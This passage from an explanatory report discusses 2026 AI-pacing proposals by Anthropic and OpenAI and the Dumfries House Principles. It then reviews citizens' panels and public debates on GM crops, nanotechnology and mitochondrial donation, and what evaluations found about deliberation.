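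Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in an essay on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the risks depend heavily on developers' choices, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. He said Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, from November to January to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as calling the six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

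Anthropic continued smaller research projects and said it would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original start date, will not see the new one, and have only the company's word for when the work is good enough. The post concedes that Anthropic mentioned the delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing is good evidence that the company did postpone something, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether January is the right time to start.

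Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day hold after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the hold, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Anthropic decides which research falls into each category, and the same experiment can easily serve both purposes.

### Turning promises into law

Amodei argued that voluntary steps are not enough. He asked Congress to require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators with access similar to employees', and to let a regulator block the training or release of a dangerous model. Developers would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the regulator could extend this period considerably.

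Like Fisher in the nanotechnology laboratory, the embedded evaluators could see everyday decisions, but they would inspect as well as ask questions. The METR and Redwood review suggests that outsiders with good access can find things a company has missed. The evaluators would have more influence than Rabinow only if an authority could act on their findings.

The waiting period is weaker than a stage gate because it ends automatically unless the regulator steps in. Amodei's proposal to block models that fall short of the safety standard for their capability level is closer to SPICE's criteria, because a developer would have to show that it had met the standard, however long that took.

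OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a plan of their own on the same day. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit in steps as developers proved their safeguards. They suggested tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparison hard. UA.News notes that the plan does not specify the government's role or any penalty for breaking the rules.

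These ideas have drawn opposing criticisms. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that big companies would write rules that small rivals could not afford to follow. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports both his objection and safety advocates' concern that smaller, downloadable models can be dangerous too. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but would leave a regulator to set the threshold. Until it does, small developers can't tell whether they would face the costs Sacks warns about.

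By contrast, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the plan a step in the right direction but too weak. He expects making advanced AI safe to take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause followed by an attempt at an international agreement. If he is right about the time needed, six weeks or 90 days would make little difference. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree about how hard the technical problem is and how China would respond, and a short pause won't reveal much about either.

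Competition also makes Asilomar an imperfect model. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that researchers' voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been enough. The 1974 moratorium held for long enough because governments soon replaced it with rules, and because a biologist who waited a few months mainly risked losing credit for a discovery. An AI company that pauses also risks losing customers and investors. An agreement between companies to slow down may break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan's article found no new laws and no real enforcement.

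### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 King Charles III held a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch ten voluntary principles for AI. He had brought industry leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts international discussions, then organised the confidential talks that produced the principles. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that took part, but does not list signatories.

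The principles include prudence at the frontier, human responsibility when the stakes are highest, AI that is safe and honest by design, and a fair division of benefits and burdens. They are not meant as a system of regulation. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that absolute limits on biological weapons, self-copying AI systems and attacks on critical systems are left to a future international agreement.

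Confidential talks can help rivals speak frankly, and the participants agreed on a text within three months. But the public can't tell which stronger commitments any of them proposed, or who objected. Journalists sat in on Asilomar, so readers could learn how the biologists had reached their compromise. The biologists also left with a list of experiments and the precautions for each. Nobody could use the Dumfries principles in the same way to decide whether OpenAI should have restarted training on 1 October, because the company and a critic could cite the same sentence to support opposite views of whether it had been prudent.

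The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, appreciated the initiative because it goes beyond regulation to questions about values. Those questions matter, and Asilomar was weaker for leaving them out. Shared principles may also make reckless behaviour more embarrassing for a company. But embarrassment is the only penalty so far, and it works only if outsiders find out what the company did.

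The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to go further and hopes leaders of the G20 major economies will ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Anthropic plans to start training its next model ten months earlier, in January 2027.

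## Citizens' panels on genes and nanomaterials

The residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned enough in a few months to propose rules for it. A citizens' panel is a repeatable form of this exercise. Organisers choose a small group of lay people, usually by lot or quota, to hear evidence, deliberate and report. Governments and researchers have tried such panels, and much larger public debates, on modified crops, nanomaterials and a new fertility treatment. The participants' influence depended largely on whether anyone was about to make a decision they could affect.

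### How a Danish consensus conference works

The Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, developed the consensus conference in the 1980s, and many organisers have since copied it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*, members of parliament could ask for a conference several months before they had to act on an issue, so that the panel's report was ready for their debate. Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, describes how the board recruited people, and Process Arts' *Consensus Conference+Method* sets out the later steps.

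| Step | Usual practice | How it can bias the result |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Politicians or the board choose the topic, and the panel writes questions for the experts | A topic such as "how should we regulate this?" leaves out "do we need it?" |
| Recruitment | The board invites 2,000 people at random, asks those interested to write a letter about themselves and their motives, and picks about 14 | People with strong opinions or free time are more likely to apply |
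| Briefing | The panel studies the subject over two weekends | Whoever writes the background papers chooses which facts to include |
| Witnesses | The panel helps to choose experts with opposing views | Members may know only the experts whom the organisers suggest |
| Facilitation | A facilitator leads the discussions | Confident speakers may dominate, or the facilitator may push for agreement |
| Report | The panel questions the experts in public for two to four days, then writes a joint statement | Members may drop an objection to reach agreement |
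| Response | Politicians receive the report but don't have to follow it | They can quote the parts they like |

The letter of application makes recruitment less random than it sounds. If 10% of the population is very worried about a technology, and these people are four times as likely as everyone else to apply, they will make up about 31% of the applicants. The board picks a mixture of ages, occupations and regions, but this doesn't correct the imbalance of opinion if worried people of every age apply more often.

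If 40% of a country opposes a technology, about 15% of randomly chosen 14-person panels will have a majority of opponents. Panel members also end up knowing far more about the subject than their neighbours do. A panel is therefore a poor way to measure public opinion, but it is better at finding out which arguments persuade ordinary people who have heard the evidence.

Members also depend on witnesses for facts they have no time to check. At a Danish conference on gene therapy in 1995, experts told the panel that patents can't cover medical treatments. European law does exclude methods of treatment from patents, but companies can patent the drugs used in them. A panel that didn't know to ask about drugs could have misjudged how much money was at stake. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007), a study of a 2003 Danish conference on environmental economics, argues that struggles over expert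 authority pervade this kind of public participation.

The panel's joint statement can hide disagreement, a weakness similar to the one Andy Stirling complained about in committee reports. *The Danish Consensus Conference* explains that the panel doesn't reach consensus by majority vote or negotiation. If two of the 14 members still object on the last night, the others may settle on wording vague enough for everyone to accept, and politicians then never learn what the objection was. A panel can avoid this by printing minority views.

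After a citizens' panel considered gene technology in industry and agriculture at a 1987 conference, the Danish parliament decided not to fund work on genetically modified animals in a research programme. Parliament might have made the same decision without the panel, but it had not yet decided when the panel reported.

### Britain asks about modified crops

In 2003 the British government held a much bigger exercise, a public debate on genetically modified crops. The "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s had damaged trust in official scientific advice, and campaigners had attacked field trials of the crops. An advisory commission had recommended holding the debate before ministers decided whether farmers could grow the crops commercially. Ministers agreed, and also ordered a science review and an economic study.

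An independent board ran the debate, called "GM Nation?", on a budget of about £500,000. It began in November 2002 with nine workshops, eight of them for people with no involvement in the issue, so that their questions could shape the agenda. The main debate took place over six weeks in June and July 2003. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, who were its official evaluators, describe three main ways of taking part besides the debate's website:

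- **Open meetings.** Six large meetings attracted about 1,000 people in total. Councils and other organisations hosted about 40 more, and local groups held several hundred. The organisers estimated total attendance at 20,000.
- **A questionnaire.** People returned more than 36,500 forms, about half of them online.
- **Closed groups.** The organisers recruited 77 people to reflect the British population and divided them into ten groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and in between its members looked into the subject and kept diaries.

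Responses to the questionnaire were the most hostile to modified crops, according to *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, an article on GMWatch, a site that campaigns against such crops. The evaluators also commissioned a survey of the general public just after the debate, which found far fewer firm opponents, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*.

| Source of opinions | How people came to take part | Main result |
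|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, more than 36,500 forms | They chose to fill it in | 54% never wanted modified crops grown in the UK, and only 8% were happy to eat modified food |
| Closed groups, 77 people | Organisers recruited a cross-section of the public | Most were unsure and wanted delay and more tests, but not a permanent ban |
| Survey, 1,363 people | Interviewers visited a representative sample at home | 36% were opposed, 13% in favour and 39% undecided |

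These percentages come from different questions, so they cannot be directly compared. But Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues compared answers to equivalent questions in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (2005) and confirmed that the people who returned forms did not represent the public. British opinion was divided and often ambivalent, though the survey did support some of the debate's other findings, including widespread concern about the risks. Ipsos' *GM Food*, which gives the main results, reports that 79% of people wanted organisations separate from government to regulate genetically modified food.

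Campaigners had encouraged their supporters to take part. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) reported that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour. The Agricultural Biotechnology Council, an industry body, claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this, according to *GM crops? No thanks*. Much of the imbalance could have arisen without orchestration, because people who dislike modified food have more reason to spend an evening discussing it than people who have hardly thought about it.

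### Were the closed groups a fair check?

The board treated the 77 people in the closed groups as a control. It concluded from their answers that the wider public was not completely different from the people who came to the meetings. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes how Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend challenged this in a letter to *Nature*.

The closed groups were too small for a precise comparison. Even in a random sample of 77 people, a percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points. Their members' views also changed over two weeks of looking into the subject. They saw more benefits for medicine and for developing countries but worried more about the risks. The groups were therefore useful for finding out how people react when they learn about modified crops, which a survey of people who haven't studied the subject can't show.

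The change also depended on what the members happened to read. The board's report noted that most relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties, without checking their accuracy. A Danish panel could have asked scientists on both sides about the same claims.

### What ministers decided

UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004) summarises the results of the debate and the three other pieces of evidence that ministers had. A panel of 26 people, led by the government's chief scientist, found that existing modified crops posed very little risk to human health and were unlikely to spread into the countryside. An economic study expected little benefit in the short term, partly because shoppers and supermarkets didn't want the crops. Farm trials found that modified beet and spring oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the ordinary varieties, because farmers could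 kill more of the weeds that support insects and birds, but that modified maize was better than ordinary maize.

The science panel took up questions that the public had raised, much as the National Research Council had recommended in the 1990s. But the panel did not report until July, and the farm results came out in October, three months after the debate ended. So the participants never discussed the evidence that would matter most to the decision.

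In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the beet and oilseed rape but agree in principle to the maize, with conditions. An opposition MP, John Whittingdale, asked what the point of the debate had been if the government was going to ignore it (Hansard, 2004). He also objected to the maize trials because farmers had sprayed the ordinary maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that the European Union was phasing out. Beckett replied that the debate had never been a referendum, and that independent scientists had reassessed the maize results and still considered them valid.

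Ministers would probably have made the same choices without the debate. They rejected the two crops that had harmed wildlife in the trials and accepted the one that had not. Rowe and colleagues found that the debate's results had no clear influence on later policy. Beckett was right that forms filled in by volunteers shouldn't settle national policy. But as Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues point out, the government had promised to take lay people's views into account. It hadn't said how much weight those views would carry, so nobody could tell whether it kept the promise.

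The board had also been vague about its aims. The evaluators received its list of objectives only after the first workshop, and they couldn't properly measure some of them, such as holding an "innovative" debate. People at the large meetings mostly enjoyed them and thought the organisers were fair, which counts in the debate's favour but doesn't show that it had any influence.

Three weeks after Beckett's announcement, Bayer, the only company authorised to grow modified maize in Britain, gave up its plans. It said government constraints had made the crop "economically non viable", according to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004). The participants who wanted no early commercial growing got the outcome they wanted, but probably not because of what they had said at the meetings. Public opinion may have had more effect through supermarkets, which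 were already keeping modified ingredients out of their own-brand food.

### Starting earlier with nanotechnology

The British government had consulted the public about genetically modified crops when one was almost ready to plant. Scientists and officials hoped to avoid a fight over nanotechnology like the one over crops by consulting people earlier, while researchers could still change course. This approach is known as "upstream" engagement. *Moving engagement “upstream”?* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007) examined an inquiry that helped promote it.

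The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published the inquiry's report in 2004. They recommended public dialogue and advised regulators to treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances. A survey for the report found that only 29% of people in Britain had heard of nanotechnology, so there was little existing opinion to consult. In 2005 the government funded four trial dialogues, each with a different partner. The Environment Agency's *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology* describes the one the agency joined.

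Greenpeace co-sponsored a separate exercise, NanoJury UK, in 2005. According to IIED, a British research institute, the organisers chose jurors at random and let them spend the first six weeks on a subject they chose themselves, the exclusion of young people, and the next six on nanotechnology. One juror, a taxi driver from Halifax, said that the word "nano" had meant nothing to him at first, openDemocracy reported.

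The jurors made 20 recommendations, according to Soft Machines' *Nanojury UK*. They wanted more money for medical uses of nanotechnology and saw promise in renewable energy, but also asked for better labels and safety tests. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon took this balance as a sign that scientists and businesses need not fear that the public will see only the risks. Since 2013, European law has required cosmetics companies to mark nanomaterials in their ingredient lists. The jury deserves little credit for this rule, because the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended such labels the year before it met.

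American researchers adapted the Danish model for the National Citizens' Technology Forum in March 2008. Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement* reports that 86 people, in six panels across the country, discussed the use of nanotechnology and related fields to improve human abilities. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 82% before the forum to 66% afterwards. Shipman (2008), in *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*, presents the exercise as evidence that ordinary citizens can deliberate usefully. The two percentages don't show whether the discussions or the briefing materials made people more cautious.

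The American organisers had told recruits that they would produce recommendations for policymakers, but *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* notes that the forum had no formal link to any policymaker's decision. Members might influence policy indirectly, for instance if officials read their report, though nobody had agreed to respond to it.

### France's disrupted debate

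France had already held a calm discussion of nanotechnology in 2006 and 2007, when a panel of 15 citizens in the Paris region heard experts and concluded that the technology was economically unavoidable but needed strict regulation. In 2009, seven ministries commissioned a national debate on how the country should develop and regulate nanotechnology in general.

The organisers planned 17 public meetings between October 2009 and February 2010. After protesters disrupted those in Lille and Clermont-Ferrand, the organisers cancelled the next one, in Grenoble, and tried a new format, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le débat public réorganisé*. They held the last sessions over the internet. *Le gouvernement s’engage*, in the same newspaper, reports that they had hoped for 10,000 to 15,000 people at the meetings, but only 3,216 came, and fewer than ten real discussions took place. The head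 of the national debate commission insisted that the debate had still happened, arguing in part that press coverage had made more people aware of nanotechnology.

Pièces et main d'œuvre (2010), a group of opponents, called the debate a promotional tour. The protesters had no right to decide for everyone else that discussion was pointless, and they stopped critics of nanotechnology from speaking as well as supporters. But their suspicion had some basis. Grenoble had opened a large nanotechnology research centre in 2006, and the 2009 law that ordered the debate had already set the goal of making companies declare the nanomaterials they produce. The debate therefore probably wasn't the reason France introduced this requirement in 2013.

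The commission's own annual report offers a better explanation for the poor attendance. According to CNDP's *Rapport d’activité 2009/2010* (2010), people take part when they feel they can influence an upcoming decision about a project they know about. Citizens at the nanotechnology meetings had no single project to discuss and no clear decision to influence.

### Did early discussion steer research?

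The British and American panels had the same difficulty without the protests. The Council for Science and Technology, which advised the British government and reviewed its progress after two years, observed that nanotechnologies have only the tiny size of their materials in common. A jury on "nanotechnology" therefore has to consider sunscreen, computer chips and cancer drugs together. It can reasonably ask for safety tests and honest labels, but that advice doesn't easily help a research manager choose between two projects.

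In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds British research, held public workshops on a narrower subject, medical nanotechnology. It took the results into account when deciding what a new programme should fund. No product existed yet, but the council had money to allocate and several options to compare. Early discussion can therefore affect research, although most of the nanotechnology exercises had little visible effect on funding decisions.

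### Approving mitochondrial donation

British regulators faced a much more specific question with mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and often fatal disease. Doctors in Newcastle wanted to move the parents' nuclear DNA from a fertilised egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. According to the Genomics Education Programme, about 99.9% of the child's DNA would still come from the parents. A girl born this way could pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children. The law did not yet allow doctors to offer this procedure to patients.

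The decision took several steps:

1. Between 2011 and 2014, experts appointed by the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the fertility regulator, reviewed the science three times. They found no evidence that the technique was unsafe but asked for more experiments.
2. In 2012 and 2013 the HFEA ran a public dialogue with workshops, a representative survey, open meetings and an open questionnaire. It reported broad support for allowing the treatment under strict regulation.
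3. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved detailed rules by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords then approved them too.
4. After another scientific review, the HFEA licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. It also assesses each application individually.

People in the workshops could discuss evidence that scientists had already reviewed, which participants in "GM Nation?" could not do for the farm trials. MPs then voted on a specific set of rules, and the HFEA could still refuse particular cases. The question was also easier than the one about crops because the treatment was for a small number of families who wanted it, whereas pollen from GM crops could spread to neighbouring fields. However, neither the children nor their descendants could consent.

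Critics objected to how officials and scientists had framed the choice. Supporters often compared the treatment to changing a battery, which made the donor's DNA sound trivial. The government said the treatment was not genetic modification, using a working definition that covered only changes to nuclear DNA. Robert Winston, a fertility specialist who supported the treatment, replied that of course it was. Other critics thought the discussion focused on patients' hopes and neglected both the women who would have to donate eggs and alternatives such as ordinary egg donation or adoption.

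These objections were serious because people in a workshop may answer differently if they hear "new batteries" than if they hear "inherited genetic change". The wording's effect on the final decision is harder to judge, because MPs also heard opponents in the House of Commons call the treatment genetic modification before voting.

Officials also had to decide which evidence of public opinion to trust. When the health department consulted on draft rules in 2014, most of the roughly 1,850 responses opposed them. The government replied that it was asking how to allow the treatment, not whether to. "GM Nation?" had shown good reason not to treat volunteers' responses as a vote, but people who opposed the treatment altogether could fairly complain that the consultation excluded their main objection.

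In July 2025 the Newcastle team published its first detailed results in *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-two women had started or completed the treatment, and eight babies had been born, all healthy at birth. According to EMJ's *Eight Babies Born After Mitochondrial Donation in Groundbreaking IVF Procedure*, the mother's faulty DNA was reduced by 95% to 100% in six of the babies and by 77% to 88% in the other two.

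The results are encouraging, but the Genomics Education Programme notes that three of the eight children had health issues. Even if the treatment caused none of these, eight cases are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a serious complication that affects up to about 31% of children. The public learned from a newspaper in 2023 that the first babies had been born, but Scientific American reports that few details about their health were available until the team published its results two years later.

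## What evaluations found about deliberation

The public dialogue held before mitochondrial donation is harder to evaluate than the treatment itself, which doctors can assess by following the health of the children born after it. This is partly because people want different things from deliberation, and an exercise can do well on one and badly on another. For example, people at the "GM Nation?" meetings mostly thought the organisers were fair, but the debate had no clear influence on policy.

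| Outcome | How researchers usually measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Better decisions | Costs, or ratings by participants and observers | Nobody sees the decision that officials would otherwise have made |
| Better-informed participants | The same factual questions for participants and a control group | People may forget what they learned |
| Public acceptance | Surveys of participants or the wider public | People can accept a bad decision |
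| Influence on policy | Comparing recommendations with later laws and spending | The government may have planned the change anyway |

The best evidence concerns what participants learn, because researchers can select participants by lottery and compare them with people who were not selected. Evidence about how citizens' panels affect national decisions is weaker, because researchers cannot observe the same decision made both with and without a panel.

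### Beierle's 239 cases

Thomas Beierle, of the American research institute Resources for the Future, wanted to know whether involving the public makes environmental decisions worse. He doubted he could find enough similar decisions made without public involvement to compare, so in *The Quality of Stakeholder‐Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2002) he analysed 239 published case studies. An earlier version (Beierle, 2000) describes the method and gives detailed results.

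His team screened more than 1,800 case studies and kept American ones from 1970 onwards that involved a government agency and gave enough detail. Most of those kept concerned a single place, such as a polluted site or a park. Three researchers coded over 100 features of each case, usually as low, medium or high, and left out scores that were only informed guesses. Before coding alone, they practised in pairs until they agreed two-thirds of the time.

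The team could rate the quality of the outcome in 172 cases, and rated 117 high, 24 medium and 31 low. It used eight criteria, including whether the decision was more cost-effective than the likely alternative and whether participants had contributed new information. About 81% of negotiations and mediations scored high, compared with 53% of public meetings. One success was at Fernald, a nuclear weapons site in Ohio, where a citizens' committee spent two years working out a clean-up plan with the help of consultants. The Department of Energy credited the plan with saving more than $2 billion.

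These results are weaker than one might expect from the number of cases. Each case was usually compared with an alternative that participants or the case study's author had imagined. The researchers also assumed that any information from the public was better than none, so a case could score high just because people had contributed some information. They rated 72 of the 172 cases on a single criterion. They could judge cost-effectiveness in only 18 cases, half of which scored high.

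Beierle checked for bias by comparing cases written up by insiders, or chosen to illustrate a success or failure, with the rest. In the first group 73% scored high, compared with 68% of the others. So insiders probably didn't exaggerate much, but this check can't detect failures that nobody wrote about. Processes that sought consensus also tended to have more time, more money and more committed participants, any of which could explain their better scores.

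### The 2008 review

The National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) concluded that participation, when done correctly, improves the quality of federal agencies' decisions and their legitimacy among the people affected. Its chapter on the evidence, "The Effects of Public Participation", is more cautious. The reviewers found few controlled experiments and relied mainly on studies that compared several cases. They warned that people who favour participation may be more likely to study it, and that a participatory process can have worse results than a less participatory one.

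Some evaluations had a comparison group. One compared eight environmental rules that the EPA had negotiated with interest groups to six that it had written in the usual way. The 152 people surveyed rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the science, but those rules led to lawsuits just as often. Another study compared 20 estuaries in a federal programme of participatory planning with ten outside it. People in the programme reported more trust and fairness, but scored worse on a measure of actual cooperation. In both studies, participation improved people's opinions more than their behaviour, though the agencies hadn't chosen at random where to use it.

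Beierle and Cayford scored the 239 cases on five goals, such as resolving conflict, building trust and improving the substance of decisions. Cases that did well on one goal tended to do well on the others, with a median correlation of 0.46. The reviewers took this as evidence that agencies don't have to sacrifice quality to win acceptance. But people who enjoyed a process may rate all of it more highly, including the science, and negotiators sometimes reach agreement by leaving out difficult people or issues.

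### An Austrian assembly with a control group

In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn set up a citizens' assembly to discuss wealth inequality and give away €25 million. The organisers invited 10,000 residents at random. An algorithm then chose 50 members from those who volunteered, using a lottery designed to make the group resemble the population. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) used this lottery as an experiment, comparing the members with volunteers who had not been chosen.

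After six weekends, members were about 31 percentage points more likely to know roughly how much of the country's wealth the richest 1% own. Only 14% of the control group knew. Members also agreed much more about how to design wealth and inheritance taxes, especially about exempting the first €1 million. They did not become more supportive of such taxes, but support among the volunteers was already close to the maximum. Nor did they become more politically active or more confident that they could influence politics. The main estimates for both were slightly negative.

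This comparison covers only 38 members, so the figures are rough. A separate survey showed that the volunteers were also more politically active and more supportive of redistribution than Austrians in general. Matching the population on characteristics such as age and education had not removed these differences.

Assemblies with links to elected politicians did better on political confidence. *The Impact of Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Resilience* studied 435 Germans who took part in assemblies with their members of parliament, and compared them with 2,748 other people from the same districts. The participants' trust in politics, confidence and political activity all rose. *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies* found that members of a Lisbon assembly run by the local government learned about the issue and became more confident that their voices mattered.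 Disslbacher and colleagues suspect that the Austrian assembly did worse because it had no such links. Its members fully controlled €25 million but had no say over tax law. This explanation is plausible, though the three assemblies differed in many other ways.

People can also learn from a panel without joining it. *Citizens' Jury Statement Increased Readers' Knowledge of the Issue* (Leino, Jäske and Setälä, 2026) reports this effect among readers of a jury's statement on forest policy.

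### When discussion makes people more extreme

In the summer of 2005, 63 people in Colorado met in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group came from either mostly liberal Boulder or mostly conservative Colorado Springs. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) found that the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The gap between the cities widened and differences within the groups shrank, according to another version of the paper. In a like-minded group, people hear mostly arguments for their own side, and anyone with doubts may keep quiet.

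The political scientist James Fishkin runs discussions called deliberative polls. He invites a random sample of people, gives them balanced briefings and puts them in small moderated groups, where they can prepare questions for experts. At one poll, the share of Republicans who wanted to force undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Most changes are smaller. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls and found no regular or strong move towards extremes. If anything, the groups tended slightly towards moderation.

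Mixing people with different views probably helps limit polarisation, but other features of deliberation must matter too. In 2012 Grönlund, Herne and Setälä had Finns discuss immigration in either mixed or like-minded groups, all with balanced information, moderators and rules for discussion. People with anti-immigrant views became more tolerant even in the like-minded groups. In another Finnish experiment, 187 people discussed the status of the Swedish language in like-minded groups. Groups without rules or a facilitator tended to polarise, while rules and facilitation reduced this.

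So the Colorado result seems to depend on like-minded people talking without much structure. Sunstein (2000) himself accepted that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise, and credited the setting and the briefing materials. But structure doesn't always prevent polarisation. Juries hear evidence from both sides, yet their punitive awards tend to be far higher than the median juror wanted beforehand, according to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*. One possible reason is that jurors have to agree on a figure, while Fishkin's participants give their final opinions in a private questionnaire. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Deliberation and Polarization*, however, 216 people divided money between themselves and a refugee organisation, and discussion consistently moderated the results.

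As at the Danish conferences, whoever writes the briefing chooses which facts to include. Many Republicans at Fishkin's event had worried that immigrants didn't pay taxes. They learned that undocumented immigrants pay a good deal in taxes, which another briefing might have left out.

### Too much public influence, or too little?

Stephen Breyer, an American judge who later joined the Supreme Court, thought the public already had too much influence. In his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, he argued that public alarm pushes Congress into strict laws, which make agencies spend heavily on tiny risks. One of his examples was a dispute over spending $9.3 million to remove the last of the pollution from a waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was a swamp, so no children played there. Children could already have eaten small amounts of the soil safely on 70 days a year, and the extra work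 would have raised this to 245 days. Breyer wanted a small group of expert officials, protected from political pressure, to set priorities across agencies. Sunstein has similarly argued for relying on specialists and cost-benefit analysis, because frightened people tend to ignore how unlikely a disaster is.

Slovic's argument that people reasonably care about fairness and consent doesn't justify spending $9.3 million on a swamp. A better reply to Breyer is that his evidence concerns pressure from voters and the news, and people who have spent months studying a problem may want something different. The Fernald committee had strong reasons to demand the most expensive clean-up, but it proposed a cheaper one. Only 18 cases have cost-effectiveness scores, so nobody can say how typical this was.

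Insulated experts also make mistakes. British government scientists misjudged how long radioactive caesium would stay in Cumbria's grass, an error that outside criticism might have corrected earlier. Neither Beierle nor the 2008 reviewers tested whether panels or insulated experts save more lives for the same money, the comparison most needed to judge Breyer's proposal.

The British sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers, argues that institutions used to blame public opposition on ignorance and now blame it on a lack of trust, which they hope to build through public engagement. In his view, they ask people whether a risk is acceptable but don't let them question the institutions' own assumptions about what the technology is for and who should control it.

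In an experiment described in the 2008 review, a researcher gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator that NASA planned to use in space. Some read that experts had planned the mission, and others read that public participation had counted equally. The second group was more supportive of the decision, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. An agency could therefore gain support just by announcing that the public took part, even if their participation changed nothing.

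Some agencies have kept tight control of the discussion. At the Lipari landfill in New Jersey in the early 1980s, the EPA restricted the agenda of its public meetings so much that residents contributed little, and the clean-up stayed controversial. But Wynne's criticism doesn't fit every case. In the 1970s, a mediation about whether to dam the Snoqualmie River in Washington State became a discussion of how to control floods while protecting farms, towns and open land. Beierle's team found 25 cases in which participants had widened the problem like this and only four in which they had clearly failed to, though authors may not report such failures.

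A defender of official consultations could reply that someone has to limit the question. France's national debate on nanotechnology had almost no limits and gave people no clear decision to influence. The 2008 review nevertheless took part of Wynne's concern seriously. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* quotes the review's warning that the power to define the questions is "critical", and its advice that agencies commit to using the results. Agencies can act on both points if they let participants challenge the question at the start and explain in writing any change they refuse to make.

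### Do governments follow the advice?

Breyer's worry would apply more strongly to citizens' panels if governments usually followed the panels' advice. Challies, Newig and colleagues, who analysed 307 environmental decisions, mostly in Europe and North America, note that researchers have paid little attention to whether participants' proposals inform policy and get carried out. Beierle found no consistent link between good participation and what governments later did in a group of planning exercises around the Great Lakes. The evidence is more encouraging for scientific assessments of global problems such as ozone depletion, which had more influence when their intended users took part, according to the 2008 review. But those users were often officials, who had more power to act on the results than a panel of lay people would.

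Measuring influence by counting adopted proposals is difficult because people disagree about what to count. In 2020 a French citizens' convention made 149 proposals on climate change, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to take forward all but three. One proposal was to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours. The law that followed set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes. A minister and a disappointed member of the convention could disagree about whether that proposal was adopted or rejected.

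Suppose a government passes three of a panel's ten proposals unchanged, weakens four and rejects three. The adoption rate is 30% or 70%, depending on whether the weakened proposals count as adopted. If ministers had already planned two of the three they passed unchanged, the panel can claim full credit for only one. The rate also gives a new cosmetics label the same weight as a new tax.

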